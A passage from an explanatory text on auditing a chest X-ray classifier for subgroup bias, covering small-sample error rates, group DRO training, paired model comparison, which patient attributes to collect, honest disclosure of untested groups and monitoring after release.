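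Part of this disagreement disappears when training and testing are considered separately. Training on many small groups is risky because networks generalize poorly from groups with a few dozen examples. Testing on small groups cannot harm the classifier, and the main risk is false alarms. Developers can reasonably train on a few well-chosen groups, test on more, and search all recorded combinations for poor performance, as long as they confirm any finding on new data.

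A cell can have too few people for a separate error rate to be useful. Four errors among 20 people are compatible with any true error rate from about 6% to 44%. A hospital that would use the classifier at 6% but not at 44% cannot decide from that result. The developers should then collect more data on the cell, or combine it with a similar one and state that they have not tested it separately. Leaving the cell out without saying so is the worst option, because readers may assume the classifier passed on it.

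### Decisions for the X-ray classifier

The X-ray developers first have to decide whether to use their race data in training. They can train one model by balancing only ill and healthy patients, and another with group DRO on race and diagnosis. A poor grouping can reduce performance, so the simpler model is the better default unless the group DRO model performs clearly better over several runs.

Results by race alone could still hide harm to women, so the developers should run both models on the audit sample before choosing. Testing both on the same people makes it easier to detect a difference in a small sample. Suppose the first model is wrong about 30 of 100 Black women and the second about 20. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of 100, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if both were tested on the same women, and the second model corrects 15 of the first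 model's mistakes and adds 5 new ones, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

Sex is the best attribute to collect next. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more underdiagnosis among women in the largest X-ray collection, and a plausible cause is that breast tissue can obscure part of the lungs on an image. Women are also a large share of every racial group, so the sample can be small. Age should come soon after, since underdiagnosis can also differ widely between younger and older women. Most hospitals have dates of birth on file, so collecting age may take almost no effort.

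For training, a non-demographic label could be more useful than a demographic one. If the developers suspect that the classifier uses chest drains as a shortcut, a radiologist can mark which images show one. Alloula and colleagues got much better results from grouping by the shortcut and the class label than from grouping by the attribute across which performance differed.

If the developers release the classifier before they have a sample, the instructions for hospitals should state what they have not tested. "Tested for racial bias" would be misleading on its own. A useful statement would give the error rates for Black and white patients, separately for ill and healthy people, and the number of patients behind each figure. It would also say that nobody has tested men and women separately, and that the overall error rate for Black women could be as high as 42%. Hospitals could then have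 radiologists read every image that the classifier labels healthy, which protects patients from underdiagnosis whatever their sex.

After release, the developers should track error rates by race and diagnosis, and the makeup of each racial group. If women rose from 40% to 60% of Black patients, the error rate for Black patients would rise from 16.8% to 21.2% even if the classifier stayed the same. With 500 Black patients, a rise of that size would be well outside normal random variation. An unexplained rise in a known group's error rate can therefore be the first sign of a badly served subgroup within it.

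Missed illnesses are the hardest errors to monitor, because a hospital may learn of one only when the patient returns much sicker, and the patient may go to a different hospital. Relying on complaints would undercount them, most of all among patients with the least access to care. The developers can instead have radiologists re-read a random selection of images that the classifier labeled healthy, and ask those patients for their sex and permission to use it. Repeating this every year and after any model update or scanner change would also replace audit data that the hospital has had to delete.
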